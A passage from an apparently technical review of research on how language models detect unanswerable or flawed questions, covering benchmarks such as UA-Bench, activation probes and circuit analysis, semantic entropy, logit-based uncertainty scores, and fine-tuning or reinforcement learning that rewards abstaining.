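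These findings seem to conflict with the multiple-choice tests, in which reasoning helped models notice a deleted answer, but in those tests a model could compare its own result with the options. When a problem is missing a number, the model has no result to compare, and it can always assume a number and carry on.

### Is the question or the model at fault?

AbstentionBench accepts "I don't know" as a correct response to a question with a false premise. A model that replies "I don't know in what year Sydney became the capital" passes, even though the reply assumes that Sydney became the capital. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench to catch this error. Models reason step by step and then give either an answer or one of two labels. "Data uncertain" means that the question has no unique answer, because it is ambiguous or lacks information. "Model uncertain"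 means that the question is sound but the model cannot answer it.

UA-Bench has more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. The answerable ones are hard for a model without tools, and include mathematics olympiad problems and questions that require combining several facts. The unanswerable ones are questions without an objective answer and mathematics problems with a missing condition. The label "model uncertain" is correct for any answerable question that the model being tested fails to answer correctly, so the questions it applies to depend on the model.

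Each label has its own F1, this time the measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. For "data uncertain", recall is the share of unanswerable questions that get the label, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failed answerable questions that get it. The formulas are:

precision = recall / (recall + false-alarm rate)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model gives the label to 80% of the unanswerable questions and 40% of the answerable ones it gets wrong, precision is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73. The score for "model uncertain" works the same way with the two groups swapped. The table shows accuracy on answerable questions and both F1 scores, all in percent, for six of the 18 models.

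| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: data uncertain | Knowledge: model uncertain | Maths: accuracy | Maths: data uncertain | Maths: model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 38.1 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 | 89.8 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.4 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
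| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 18.0 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 14.4 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in both subjects, but the older GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were better at identifying the source of their uncertainty. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B never correctly labelled a failed mathematics problem "model uncertain". Ren and colleagues suggest that training models to reason makes them act as if they will find a solution, so when they don't, they attribute the failure to the question.

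The effect of thinking depends on the subject. The benchmark includes five sizes of Qwen3, each with and without thinking. On mathematics, the average of the two F1 scores was lower with thinking at all five sizes. On knowledge questions, it was higher with thinking at every size except 235B.

Ren and colleagues overrate the models' ability to recognize data uncertainty, which they regard as reasonably good and better than the models' ability to recognize their own limits. A model that labeled every question "data uncertain" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 for that label would be 66.7%. On mathematics, 9 of the 18 models scored below this. On knowledge questions only 4 did, but the best score was just 78.2%. Some models may have scored low because they answered the unanswerable questions, not because they misidentified the source of uncertainty.

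The two failures look different in the models' reasoning. One problem compares how much chocolate Marissa and Ruiz make and asks for the total, but doesn't say how much Ruiz makes. Models used symbols for the unknown amounts, then blamed themselves for not finding a number. Another question asks which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The question is clear, but models that didn't know the answer called it vague or impossible to verify.

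UA-Bench makes the distinction easier than it might be in practice, because its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. The unanswerable knowledge questions come from SelfAware, a dataset that *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced with 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones chosen for their similar meaning. Ren and colleagues kept only the unanswerable ones and took their answerable questions from elsewhere. An unanswerable question such as "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?" reads very differently from an answerable one about the history of a Wikipedia page. The incomplete mathematics problems are also mostly written in an easier style than olympiad problems. A model could partly rely on these differences, so a high score is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

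### When a user leaves out what the question is about

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by using two forms of every question. It pairs each of 142 factual questions with a version that omits the person or thing the question is about. For example, a question about the tribe of which Geronimo was a chief became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The study tested both forms on five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

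| Result | Full question | Shortened question |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Answered correctly | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Answered wrongly | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Errors among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The models attempted 471 answers to shortened questions. They said whom or what they assumed the question was about, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of these (5.7%). Hedging was also little help in telling shortened questions from full ones. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to full ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. A user who forgot to name the chief would usually get a plain answer with no sign that the model had assumed a particular chief.

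Almost half of the attempted answers to shortened questions were still correct. Some of these questions contained enough detail to suggest the original subject, so answering was not always a mistake. In those cases, an answer that stated its assumption would have been more useful than a refusal.

### What one abstention rate hides

AbstentionBench's recall counts abstentions for all six reasons together. The table shows how this could hide a large difference between two invented models, both of which should abstain on all 100 questions.

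| Questions | Model A abstains | Model B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with a false premise | 45 | 5 |
| 50 about events after training | 5 | 45 |
| Abstention rate | 50% | 50% |

Model A detects questions that have no right answer but guesses when it lacks a fact. Model B abstains when it lacks a fact but accepts false premises. Web search could correct most of A's errors by supplying recent facts. It might not help B, which would search for the year Sydney became the capital of Australia. Kirichenko and colleagues report results for each dataset and each reason for abstaining, so readers can find such differences, but a developer who compares models by their average scores would miss them.

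As in the tests that delete every right answer, a model may get a high rate by refusing too much. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision and found it generally high, so excessive refusal was not common among the models they tested. It may become common if developers train models only to raise recall.

The best protection against rewarding indiscriminate refusal is to pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one that is as similar as possible. If Model A abstains on 45 of 50 false-premise questions and on 2 of the 50 versions with the premise corrected, it can tell them apart. If Model B abstains on 5 of each, its abstentions don't depend on the premise. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the abstention rates for the two forms differed by 32 percentage points, compared with the 0 expected from a model that always refused.

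Researchers also disagree on what counts as abstaining. Suppose a user says a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without saying what it weighs. A model replies, "If she weighs 10 kg, give her 50 mg." Kirichenko and colleagues would probably count this as an abstention, because their definition includes caveats and partial answers. Sadi and colleagues would count it as an attempt, because it commits to a candidate answer. In UA-Bench it would fail, because it answers an unanswerable question.

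Graders make mistakes even when the definition of abstention is fixed. AbstentionBench uses a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide whether a reply is an abstention, and the model agreed with people on 88% of a sample. If it were equally likely to misjudge an abstention and an answer, a true recall of 20% would be measured as 27%, and 80% as 73%. Errors of this kind shrink the differences between models by only about a quarter, so they can't explain why model size had almost no effect.

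Human graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. The two raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues agreed on 92.5% of the factual replies that both had scored. But both had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the written rules counted them as abstentions. The researchers found this when they checked the labels, and changed 247 of them. The correction raised the number of abstentions among the 710 replies to shortened questions from 1 to 239.

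UA-Bench mostly avoids this problem because a simple program can read its fixed labels. In a manual check of 100 outputs, the program had read every uncertainty label correctly. However, the instructions tell the model that a question may be faulty and give it a label to use, which someone asking about a nameless chief would not do.

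## Evidence from inside language models

Asked when Sydney became the capital of Australia, a language model may name a year. It may have missed the false premise, or it may have detected the problem and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ, because a model that already detects that a question has no answer only needs a way to act on that information. To tell the two cases apart, researchers examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token.

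### The first clear test

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested three language models on questions about passages, some of which did not contain the answer. The models usually answered anyway when given an ordinary prompt, but did much better when the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable. On Natural Questions, Flan-UL2's F1 for detecting unanswerable questions rose from 13.8 to 83.9. This shows that the model can often detect unanswerable questions when the prompt mentions the possibility, but not that it does so without a hint.

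The researchers therefore went back to the ordinary prompt and trained linear probes on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from each dataset. The input to each probe was the last layer's activations for the first token of the reply. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the first layer, which represents a token without its context. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models. The last column gives the score of a classifier that labels every question unanswerable, calculated from the number of test questions of each kind.

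| Dataset | First layer | Last layer | Always "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39.4–48.4 | 82.8–90.4 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 23.0–42.2 | 85.5–87.3 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 15.1–47.4 | 75.5–78.3 | 57.4 |

The first-layer baseline makes the probes look better than they are, because a classifier that ignores its input beats that baseline on every dataset. The probes still did clearly better than the scores in the last column on SQuAD 2.0 and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, but the gain on Natural Questions was small.

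The models' lower-ranked outputs also suggested that they detected unanswerable questions. Beam search generates text by keeping several probable replies instead of one. When Flan-UL2 kept three replies to each SQuAD 2.0 question, counting "unanswerable" anywhere among them raised its F1 from 50.1 to 65.4, with no loss of accuracy on answerable questions. So for many unanswerable questions, the model ranked "unanswerable" just below an invented answer.

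A probe shows that activations contain information, but the model may not use it. Slobodkin and colleagues tested this by erasing the part of the first token's activations that lets a linear classifier separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Flan-UL2's F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the model does use this information. The erasure also reduced the share of answerable questions that the model answered exactly correctly, from 87.1% to 82.0%.

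### Reasoning models that detect a flaw and still answer

AbstentionBench found that reasoning models often invent missing information. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined whether such models first detect that something is missing. They gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems with a flaw, such as a deleted quantity, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so for 17% to 54% of the flawed problems. Otherwise, they either made up the missing detail or kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. For example, on a problem with an undefined operation, ⊗, one model kept returning to the wording and trying new assumptions.

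The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it could correctly reply "I don't know" when interrupted. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often correct. The explanations are weaker evidence, because the request reveals that the problem has a flaw.

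Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test with probes. They trained the probes on 2,000 pairs, each containing a sound and a flawed version of the same problem, and averaged the predictions over the reasoning so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. However, the probes read activations from the model's written reasoning. If the model has already written that the problem may lack information, the probes can pick up this remark, so some of the recognition they detect may not be hidden.

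In their remedy, a program checks the probe after each segment of reasoning. If the estimated probability of a flaw passes a threshold, the program inserts an instruction that forbids unstated assumptions and tells the model to stop and reply "I don't know" if anything is missing. The program can also end the reasoning early.

| Model | Abstained on flawed problems, before → after | Solved sound problems, before → after |
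|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

The inserted instruction matters, because when the program only stopped the reasoning early, Qwen3-8B invented answers to 30.3% of the flawed problems, up from 16.6% without intervention. The probe also worked better as a trigger than interrupting the model and waiting for it to reply "I don't know". R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 73.9% of the flawed problems with the probe and 41.6% with the other trigger. But none of these comparisons includes inserting the same instruction at a random point or into every problem, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the strict wording alone.

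### Surface cues and new datasets

A probe can score well by picking up the style of a question. Kamiński and colleagues measured this risk with a classifier whose only input was which words a question contains. On SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions include "Did we invent math or discover it?", this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94. The probes reached about 0.995, but word choice could explain most of that.

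Datasets that pair nearly identical answerable and unanswerable items are a better test. The word classifier scored 0.24 on the paired mathematics problems and 0.48 on a paired version of MuSiQue. The probes averaged between 0.94 and 0.98 over all the datasets, depending on the model, so wording can't explain their success on the pairs.

Probes also have to work on questions from new sources. Those trained on one set of passage questions scored an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90 on another, similar to the earlier mathematics results. Performance was erratic when the training and test questions lacked answers for different reasons. Between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0, AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model, the direction of transfer and the layer. Probes trained on SelfAware performed close to chance on the paired mathematics problems, at 0.46 to 0.57.

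Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether that failure means that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "information is missing", because when they removed the part of the activations that word choice predicts, the SelfAware probes rose above 0.65 in three of the six models.

Simpler methods seem to transfer better to new datasets. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), a trained classifier's performance dropped by 30.2% on average on unseen datasets, while a method that used a single direction in the activations lost 7.4%. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference for probes that predict whether an answer is wrong. On the model Gemma 4, an ordinary linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.65 on new benchmarks. The AUROC of a probe that used only the difference between the average activations for right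 and wrong answers fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Fitting a probe's weights closely to one dataset probably makes it rely on quirks that other datasets lack.

Conversations were harder still. Kamiński and colleagues applied probes trained on single questions to conversations in which a user reveals the necessary details one at a time. In the layers where the probes had worked best, their AUROCs were between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of four models. The probes typically signalled one or two turns too early that the model had enough information. New probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, but a word classifier applied to the user's messages did equally well.

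Good detection did not guarantee better results either. On single questions, making the model abstain whenever the probe fired worked less well than a one-line instruction to abstain. In conversations, the researchers also tested a program that was given the exact points at which information was missing and made the model ask for it. The success rate was at most 0.08 higher than with the probe, so most of the remaining failures came from how the models used the user's clarifications.

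### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Circuit analysis traces how parts of a model influence one another on the way to a reply. The parts are usually features, which are patterns of activation that respond to a recognizable concept, such as basketball. In 2025, Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, and found that the model's default behaviour is to decline. One test question asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model does not recognize. The process works roughly as follows:

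1. The word "sport" activates features that push the model towards naming a sport.
2. Features that respond to any user's question activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push it towards an apology. This happens before the model has any reason to doubt the question.
3. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" group, and the apology wins.
4. If the name is Michael Jordan instead, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

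The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, the model's reply sometimes suggested doubt.

The same process can explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to activate some "known answer" features, although the model could not reliably name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

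This account is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The analysis also covers only a few prompts, so it doesn't show how many of the model's invented answers arise this way.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

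One feature responded mainly to known names of all four types, and another mainly to unknown ones. The second responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

The researchers then steered the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, by adding a feature's direction to its activations. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

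Part of the effect comes from attention. Some attention heads normally attend back to a name to retrieve facts about it. Adding the unknown-name direction made them do this less, even for known names. The direction therefore seems to interfere with recall as well as promote refusal.

These experiments provide stronger evidence than a probe because they change the model's behaviour. But the added direction was about twice as large as the activations, so the result shows what the feature can do under a very strong intervention. In a second experiment, removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the feature contributes to refusals in normal use. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

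The features had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked it whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the features changed this only slightly.

### Why familiarity is neither kind of uncertainty

A familiar name does not guarantee that a question has an answer, or that the model can pick the right one. The table shows what a mechanism based only on familiarity would do with three questions.

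| Question | Right answer exists? | Familiar name? | Push from the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was this obscure footballer born? | Yes | No | Decline |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | Yes | Answer |
| In what year did Sydney become the capital of Australia? | No | Yes | Answer |

The mechanism helps with the first question, where the footballer has a date of birth but the model probably doesn't know it. For the last question, it makes the right response less likely. It also can't help with the list of cities that omits Canberra, because all the remaining names are familiar. A model won't necessarily fail on such questions, since other parts of it may check premises or options.

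Claude's "can't answer" features are active both when the model questions a premise and when it lacks information, so their activity alone doesn't show which reason applies.

Ferrando and colleagues found a similar mixture in a separate search for features that predict errors. With refusals excluded, the best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responded to statements such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It therefore seems to respond both to facts that nobody has established and to facts that the model gets wrong.

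### Whether sources of uncertainty have separate directions

Braun and colleagues tried to separate four sources of uncertainty: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Ambiguity resembles selection uncertainty when a question has several readings, and incompleteness resembles existence uncertainty when missing information leaves a question without an answer.

They started with published lists of words that express doubt or certainty, such as "unclear" and "doubtless", and sorted them into the four categories. For each category, they calculated which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to produce the doubtful words than the certain ones. They then adjusted the four directions to be at right angles to each other. This step would produce perpendicular directions in any model, so the right angles are not evidence that the model itself keeps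 the four categories separate.

Another experiment in the same paper tests this more directly. The researchers wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each category. In one pair, a shipment's charge is the sum of freight, duty and handling, and one version leaves out the handling cost. For each category, they averaged the difference in Qwen3.5's activations between the two versions, then looked up which words the resulting direction promoted. The direction for incompleteness promoted words such as "cannot" and "unable" in several languages, the one for ambiguity promoted "ambiguous", and the one for conflicting evidence promoted "controversial". Random directions produced no meaningful words.

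The directions for these three categories also overlapped considerably, with cosine similarities of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). The model therefore seems to represent something common to all three, perhaps that the question has a problem, along with some information about which problem it is.

It is less clear whether a developer could use these directions to tell why a particular question has no good answer. The paper's main test was predicting errors on benchmarks of ordinary, answerable questions. Among answers of similar length, a score that combines the four directions with the average entropy of the model's token probabilities reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, slightly better than entropy alone. Because the benchmark questions are answerable, this result is little evidence that the directions can identify questions with no answer.

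The paper gives individual examples for the separate categories. In one question, train tickets are half price for passengers under 16, and Sam's ticket cost £14. Qwen3.5 assumed that Sam was under 16 and gave the full fare as £28, although the question does not state Sam's age. The paper always highlights the tenth of the words with the strongest readings for incompleteness, so some words would be highlighted even in an answer to a complete question.

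Braun and colleagues also showed that steering Qwen3.5 along each direction could make it hesitate over simple questions. This is evidence that the directions influence the model's replies, but the examples come from one model and include no success rates. They also don't establish that each direction has its own effect. That would require showing that steering towards incompleteness makes the model report missing information more often than steering towards ambiguity does, and that steering towards ambiguity makes it ask more often which meaning the user intended.

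## Trials of methods that make a language model report a missing answer

A method can prevent many wrong answers without detecting that an answer is missing. Suppose a program withholds an answer whenever the model gives different answers to the same question. This prevents a wrong answer if the model names a different year each time someone asks when Sydney became the capital of Australia, but not if it names the same year every time.

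Some methods leave the model unchanged and look for signs of doubt in its outputs, while others train it to abstain. Most trials of both kinds used questions that have answers, so they show how well a method catches errors but not whether it detects when a question has no answer.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2024. It works as follows:

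1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens.
2. Put two replies in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model usually judges this.
3. Calculate each group's share p of the replies.
4. Add up −p × ln p over all the groups.

*HalluScan* (2026) uses this version, which only counts replies. Another version weights each reply by its probability. The table gives scores for invented sets of ten replies.

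| Question | Ten replies | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra 10 times | 0 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra 5 times, Sydney 5 times | 0.69 |
| In what year did Sydney become the capital? | 1901 10 times | 0 |
| In what year did Sydney become the capital? | 10 different years | 2.30 |
| In what year did Sydney become the capital? | "It never did" 10 times | 0 |

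The invented year 1901 scores 0 because all ten replies fall into one group, whose share is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The right answer "Canberra" and the right objection "It never did" also score 0, so no threshold can reject the invented year and accept these two. A high score is also ambiguous, since ten different years could mean that the question has no answer or that the model cannot reproduce the real date, and a request to name any president could produce ten different right answers.

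Language models often give the same wrong answer each time they are sampled. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked separately at questions for which all the sampled replies had the same meaning. Their figures imply that Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong about 44% of the time on a set of Chinese questions and about 25% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions. Semantic entropy gave all such questions a score of 0, so its AUROC on them was 0.5.

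Their alternative keeps the groups but scores them by the average logit of the tokens in the replies. This raised the AUROC on the unanimous questions to between 0.59 and 0.67, depending on the model and dataset, and on all questions from 0.70–0.77 to 0.75–0.81. These gains are in detecting wrong answers to ordinary questions. The score relies on the overall level of the logits, which cross-entropy training does not control, so it may work less well on other models.

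A model can consistently give a wrong answer even when it has the correct knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found such errors, which had high probability and low semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) found more of these confident errors in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. A lower temperature makes replies vary less, so how certain a model appears depends partly on a setting the developer chooses.

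### Logits as evidence

The method of Ma and colleagues, who criticized probabilities for discarding the level of the logits, needs only one reply. Like evidential deep learning, it treats logits as amounts of evidence. For each token in the reply, it takes the K candidate tokens with the largest logits. If z is the logit of one of these candidates and Z is the sum of all K, the two measures are

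AU = sum of (z / Z) × (ψ(Z + 1) − ψ(z + 1))

EU = K / sum of (z + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large numbers. AU, or aleatoric uncertainty, is high when the candidates have similar logits. EU, or epistemic uncertainty, is high when all the logits are low. A token's reliability is 1 / (AU × EU), and the reply's reliability is the average for its least reliable tokens.

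The table applies the formulas to two pairs of logits, with K = 2.

| Logits | Softmax shares | AU | EU | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 18 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 29 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 7 |

The softmax shares are the same, but EU is five times as high for the lower logits. However, the two measures are not fully separate. For logits of 20 and 18, AU is close to its maximum of 0.69, as if the candidates were nearly tied, although softmax clearly favours the first. This is because AU depends on the ratio of the logits and softmax on the difference between them.

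Ma and colleagues also prove that a training step cannot lower the sum of the K largest logits if the correct token is among them. But cross-entropy does not raise or lower all the logits together, so the largest ones gain only relative to the rest of the vocabulary. The softmax probabilities already reflect that gain, so the proof does not establish that EU contains information that softmax discards.

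The combination most relevant to missing answers is low AU with high EU, where the evidence is weak overall but one candidate leads. A model that picks the least incorrect option from a bad list might show this combination. Ma and colleagues first criticize probability-based scores for treating it as highly reliable even though the model lacks knowledge. But in their own test of answers, they class it as reliable because, they say, the model "knows what should be an appropriate answer".

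That test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions likely to make models repeat common falsehoods. The score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 on six LLaMA models, 2 to 7 points above the best alternative. Replies were marked right or wrong by their similarity to reference answers. When a language model graded them instead, the AUROC fell to between 0.57 and 0.66, and the advantage to between 0 and 4 points. For LLaMA-2 13B, averaging over all the tokens instead of the 25 least reliable ones cut the advantage over entropy from 7.3 points to 0.3.

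In another test, models labelled the emotions in tweets, and EU determined whether they added a second label. LLaMA-2 13B scored 86.2% with EU and 74.9% with entropy. This suggests that EU can help when several answers are right. Neither test used a set of questions without answers, so it is unknown whether the method detects them.

### A version for models that hide their logits

Many commercial models return only text, not the logits. In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore train a small model as a substitute. They collect ten replies from the commercial model to each of 100 prompts and train a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model to imitate them. A third model classifies replies as imitations or originals, and training continues until it can't tell them apart. To score a new commercial reply,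 they run it through the small model and calculate aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU) from its logits.

For GPT-4, the average AUROC over TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and a set of biomedical questions was 0.73. The best method that needed only text, which is related to semantic entropy, averaged 0.62. None of the three tests measured detection of missing answers separately.

The score probably does not measure GPT-4's own uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, the small model's AUROC was 0.778 before it had learned from any of GPT-4's replies and 0.808 afterwards, so most of the signal came from the small model's own estimate of how plausible a reply was. The score can still help catch errors, but it does not show whether GPT-4 had detected a false premise.

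Ma and colleagues warn that their method fails on models trained to copy a larger model's probabilities, because the logits of such models no longer show how strong the evidence is. The substitute is also trained by imitation, but from sampled text rather than probabilities, which may avoid the problem. Cui and colleagues use low AU with high EU as their example of an unreliable answer, whereas Ma and colleagues class that combination as reliable.

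### Checking whether "I don't know" changes the answer

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) proposes a stability test for multiple-choice questions. A program asks the model each question twice, the second time with "I don't know" added at a random place in the list of options. If the model picks the same answer both times, the program keeps it. Otherwise the program abstains, even if the model switched to another ordinary option.

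The trial tested the method on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Its main measure, composite risk, counts wrong answers plus abstentions on questions the model had originally answered correctly. The table gives average results per 100 questions.

| Result | Original answers | With the stability check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers given | 40.3 | 20.1 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 9.3 |
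| Composite risk | 40.3 | 29.4 |

The check withheld about two wrong answers for every right one. Adding "I don't know" as an option and accepting whatever the model chose lowered composite risk by only 2.3 points, because models rarely chose it. On one set of difficult questions, Qwen3-4B changed 21 of its wrong answers to another option and only 2 to "I don't know". The method therefore detects unstable answers, and the extra option works mainly by making the model change its choice. Any fifth option might have a similar effect, since it would also change the position of the others.

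The study did not test lists without a right answer. If Canberra is missing from the list and the model picks Sydney both times, the program keeps Sydney. The extra option doesn't help either, because "I don't know" expresses ignorance and does not let a model that detects the deletion reject every city. The benefit also shrank as accuracy rose. Composite risk fell by more than 25 points for a model that was right 32% of the time, but not at all for one that was right about 85% of the time.

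### Fine-tuning with "none of the above"

Training can address missing answers directly if the examples include questions whose right answer is missing. Tam and colleagues first showed how often models fail when "none of the above" is right. They then trained Llama 3 8B on three versions of each question: the original, one in which "none of the above" replaced the right answer, and one in which it replaced a wrong answer. The model wrote eight answers with reasoning for each version, and the researchers kept only questions with both right and wrong attempts.

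The trial compared two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce a correct attempt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of attempts and makes the correct one more likely relative to the wrong one. The baseline was the same model after fine-tuning on questions without a null option. GPQA's science questions tested whether the training carried over to new material.

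| Test | Baseline | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original questions | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| MMLU, null option is right | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| MMLU, null option is wrong | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| GPQA, null option is right | 18.2% | 24.2% | 38.9% |
| GPQA, null option is wrong | 39.0% | 34.9% | 30.0% |

DPO doubled accuracy when the null option was right but lowered it by 9.4 points when a real option was right. Tam and colleagues say the drop occurred because the baseline tended to avoid the null option, so it had only three options to guess from when the null option was wrong. This explains why the baseline did well, but the trained model also scored 8.9 points lower on questions where a real option was right than on the original questions. It probably chose the null option for some questions that had a right answer.

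The effect of DPO on overall accuracy depends on how often answers are missing. On MMLU, DPO raises accuracy by 29.2 points on questions without a right answer and lowers it by 9.4 points on the others. If every list includes a null option, overall accuracy rises only when more than 24% of the questions lack a right answer. The threshold on GPQA is 30%. If one question in twenty lacked a right answer, this training would lower overall accuracy, but it might still be worthwhile if wrong choices do more harm than needless abstentions.

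The results don't show how much better the model became at noticing deletions. The null option was right in half of the training lists that contained it, so the model may partly have learned to choose it more often. A lower threshold for choosing the null option can improve the balance between missed deletions and false null choices even if the model is no better at telling the cases apart. Comparing the rates of correct and false null choices at several thresholds would distinguish better detection from a greater tendency to choose the null option.

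### Reinforcement learning that rewards falling back

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If only right answers earn a reward, the model never gains by abstaining. Arora and colleagues therefore set the reward at 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and c, a number between 0 and 1, for a fallback. For a mathematics problem, the fallback is to reply "I don't know". As in Chow's rule, the model should answer only when its chance of success is above a threshold, which here is c.

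The reward ranks the outcomes correctly, but ordinary training can still fail to produce the behaviour. In one experiment, a small network had to solve a maze or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. With a reward of 0.1 for retreating, it stopped retreating. With 0.3 or more, it always retreated and no longer solved any mazes. Early in training the network rarely succeeds, so retreating brings more reward almost everywhere, and once it always retreats, it has no successes to learn from.

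Arora and colleagues replace the average reward with another objective:

(1 − c) × ln P(success) + c × ln P(no error)

The logarithm keeps rare successes valuable, because raising the probability of success from 1% to 2% adds as much to the first term as raising it from 40% to 80%. But the new objective also changes the best behaviour. With c = 0.8 and a problem that the model solves in 10% of its attempts, the average reward is highest if the model always falls back, whereas the new objective is highest if it still attempts the problem about 22% of the time. For a problem that the model never solves, only the second term has any effect, and it favours falling back.

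Two small Qwen3 models were trained on mathematics problems, each given with one of five instructions that varied with a parameter c. At c = 0 the instruction was to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, and at c = 0.8 it was to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a set of competition problems, the most careful instruction lowered the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

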